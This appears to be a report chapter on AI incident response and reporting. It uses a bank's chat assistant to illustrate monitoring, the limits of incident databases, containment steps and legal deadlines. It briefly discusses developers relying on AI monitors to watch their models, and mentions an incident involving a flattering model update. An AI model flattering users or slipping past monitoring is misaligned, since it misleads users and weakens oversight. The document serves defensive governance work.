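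Both companies had records of what their agents did, but nobody recognised the problem while it was happening. The volume of records makes this difficult. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to review (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). US agencies now warn against relying on AI monitors alone.

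The bank has an easier task because its assistant has only a few tools. Ordinary code can check every tool call against a list of permitted actions and block the rest. Harm to outsiders is harder to detect, since a landlord who receives a misleading letter doesn't have access to the assistant's feedback button. The bank should print a contact email address on every letter and have staff read that inbox more than once a day.

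### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

Public incident databases depend on somebody noticing and reporting an incident. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases for 2025, 55% more than for 2024, and its yearly total had stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically searches the news in many languages, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Stanford HAI relies mainly on the smaller database because human editors check each entry, so its records are better but take longer to appear. The automated monitor covers more countries but finds only what the news reports. It counted more incidents in one month than the editors did in a year, which shows that the totals depend heavily on the method.

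The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = number of uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If use doubled between 2024 and 2025 and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, a 55% rise in reports would mean that incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use didn't grow but the share of incidents that journalists covered rose by 55%, the risk would be unchanged. The databases count only reported incidents, so they can't show which of these happened. OWASP's incident record, described earlier, similarly misses attacks that leave no visible trace.

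A count also gives every incident the same weight. The flattering update to a product with 500 million weekly users would count as one incident, and so would the police tip that went to spam. The databases are still useful, because the bank can check whether its own controls would have stopped each new incident involving a customer assistant.

In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The share of organisations that rated their incident response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, while the share that said it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. These are self-assessments, so the lower ratings may reflect worse responses, harder incidents or more realistic judgement. The bank would learn more by measuring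 the hours between the start of a failure, its detection, its containment and the first notice to those affected.

The bank should treat complaints from its own customers with the same caution. If it adds a "Report a problem" button and complaints triple while the random sample still shows 14 faults a week, customers are probably reporting a larger share of the failures rather than experiencing more of them.

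### Containment, evidence and repair

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) divides the work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. They cover near-misses as well as incidents. At the bank, a near-miss might be a forbidden waiver request that only the last check stopped.

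Most of the preparation consists of making decisions before an incident, so that staff don't have to make them under pressure. The agencies recommend severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and a policy that defines responses to specific scenarios, with software to carry them out automatically. Saul (2026), who heads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises preparing a "containment decision tree" that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking the service and what would happen if it did nothing.

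The bank can compare the cost of closing the chat window with the cost of leaving it open. It has about 1,390 conversations an hour, so sending everyone to staff at $5 each would cost about $6,900 an hour, if enough staff were available. A doubled failure rate adds about seven faulty conversations an hour, which would cost about $700 even at $100 each. The bank should therefore keep the window open and either return to the old model version or hand the affected topic to staff. It can return to the old version only if its contract keeps that version available. If account records leak, the bank stops lookups at once, whatever the cost, because it can't undo the leak.

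Suppose the hourly test fails at 3 a.m., after an update to the log-in software. The response would go like this:

1. The software switches off record lookups and waivers. The assistant can still answer general questions.
2. Staff save the logs and the exact versions of the software, model and instructions, before routine deletion or a hurried repair destroys them.
3. They compare the account number at log-in with the one on every record fetched since the last successful test. Retrieval picks a wrong record about once in seven hours, so they will probably find no leak, but they have to check.
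4. The bank tells the regulators and any affected customers what it knows so far.
5. Engineers repair the fault, repeat the tests with invented accounts, and try to get around the repair.
6. The chief risk officer approves the restart, first for a small share of customers.

The agencies likewise want containment verified and strengthened before an agent resumes work. Johnson reports that they also want executives, once they know the risks, to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart. Executive involvement matters because the engineers who built a system may be too confident in their repair, and the product manager may be too eager to restart it.

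Although reporting is the last of the five stages, the bank can't wait until the other four are finished to begin it. Legal deadlines may start when the bank discovers the incident, and outsiders may need the information to protect themselves. The Medicare case shows what can happen when a company finishes its investigation before reporting.

The response to an incident also has to help the people already affected. If the assistant has quoted last year's overdraft fee, correcting the leaflet protects only future customers. The bank should search its logs for every reply that used the old version, write to the customers who received one and refund any charge that resulted from the mistake. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, it may not find all of these customers, which is another reason to detect failures early.

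General US guidance for this kind of incident is still incomplete. NIST's Internal Report 8621, which records the findings of a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, describes gaps in preparedness and response rather than a finished procedure. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to cybersecurity incidents, last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), and to explore new resources for model developers. According to the workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, NIST's planned guidance on misuse and malfunction focuses on harm to national security and public safety. A misquoted overdraft fee falls largely outside that focus, so the bank should write its own procedure now.

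### Who must be told, and how soon

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
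- serious harm to property or the environment

A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider reports a serious incident | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
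| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider reports a serious incident to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models report a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for personal data reports a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
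| US bank regulators' rule of 2021 | A bank reports a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts its business | 36 hours |

The AI Act's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify a delay like OpenAI's. In practice, this duty will start with the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 at the earliest.

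The bank's assistant isn't high-risk, so the duty doesn't cover it. If the assistant shows an Irish customer's balance to a stranger, the bank has to consider the GDPR instead, and must also tell the customer if the risk to her is high. The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to the regulator from 72 hours to 96, and requiring those reports only for high-risk breaches.

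The proposed overdraft tool would be high-risk. If it illegally discriminated against an ethnic group, that breach of fundamental rights could be a serious incident, even without an attack or technical failure. If other EU rules already require the bank to report technical failures, the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Fairness monitoring would then be the bank's main way of detecting incidents it had to report under the Act.

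In the United States, a broader duty to report cyber incidents is still pending. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, wrote in September that the rules for critical infrastructure were expected to move forward soon, though key details were uncertain. Because the rules concern cyber incidents, a wrong fee or an unfair refusal would probably not count, however many customers it affected.
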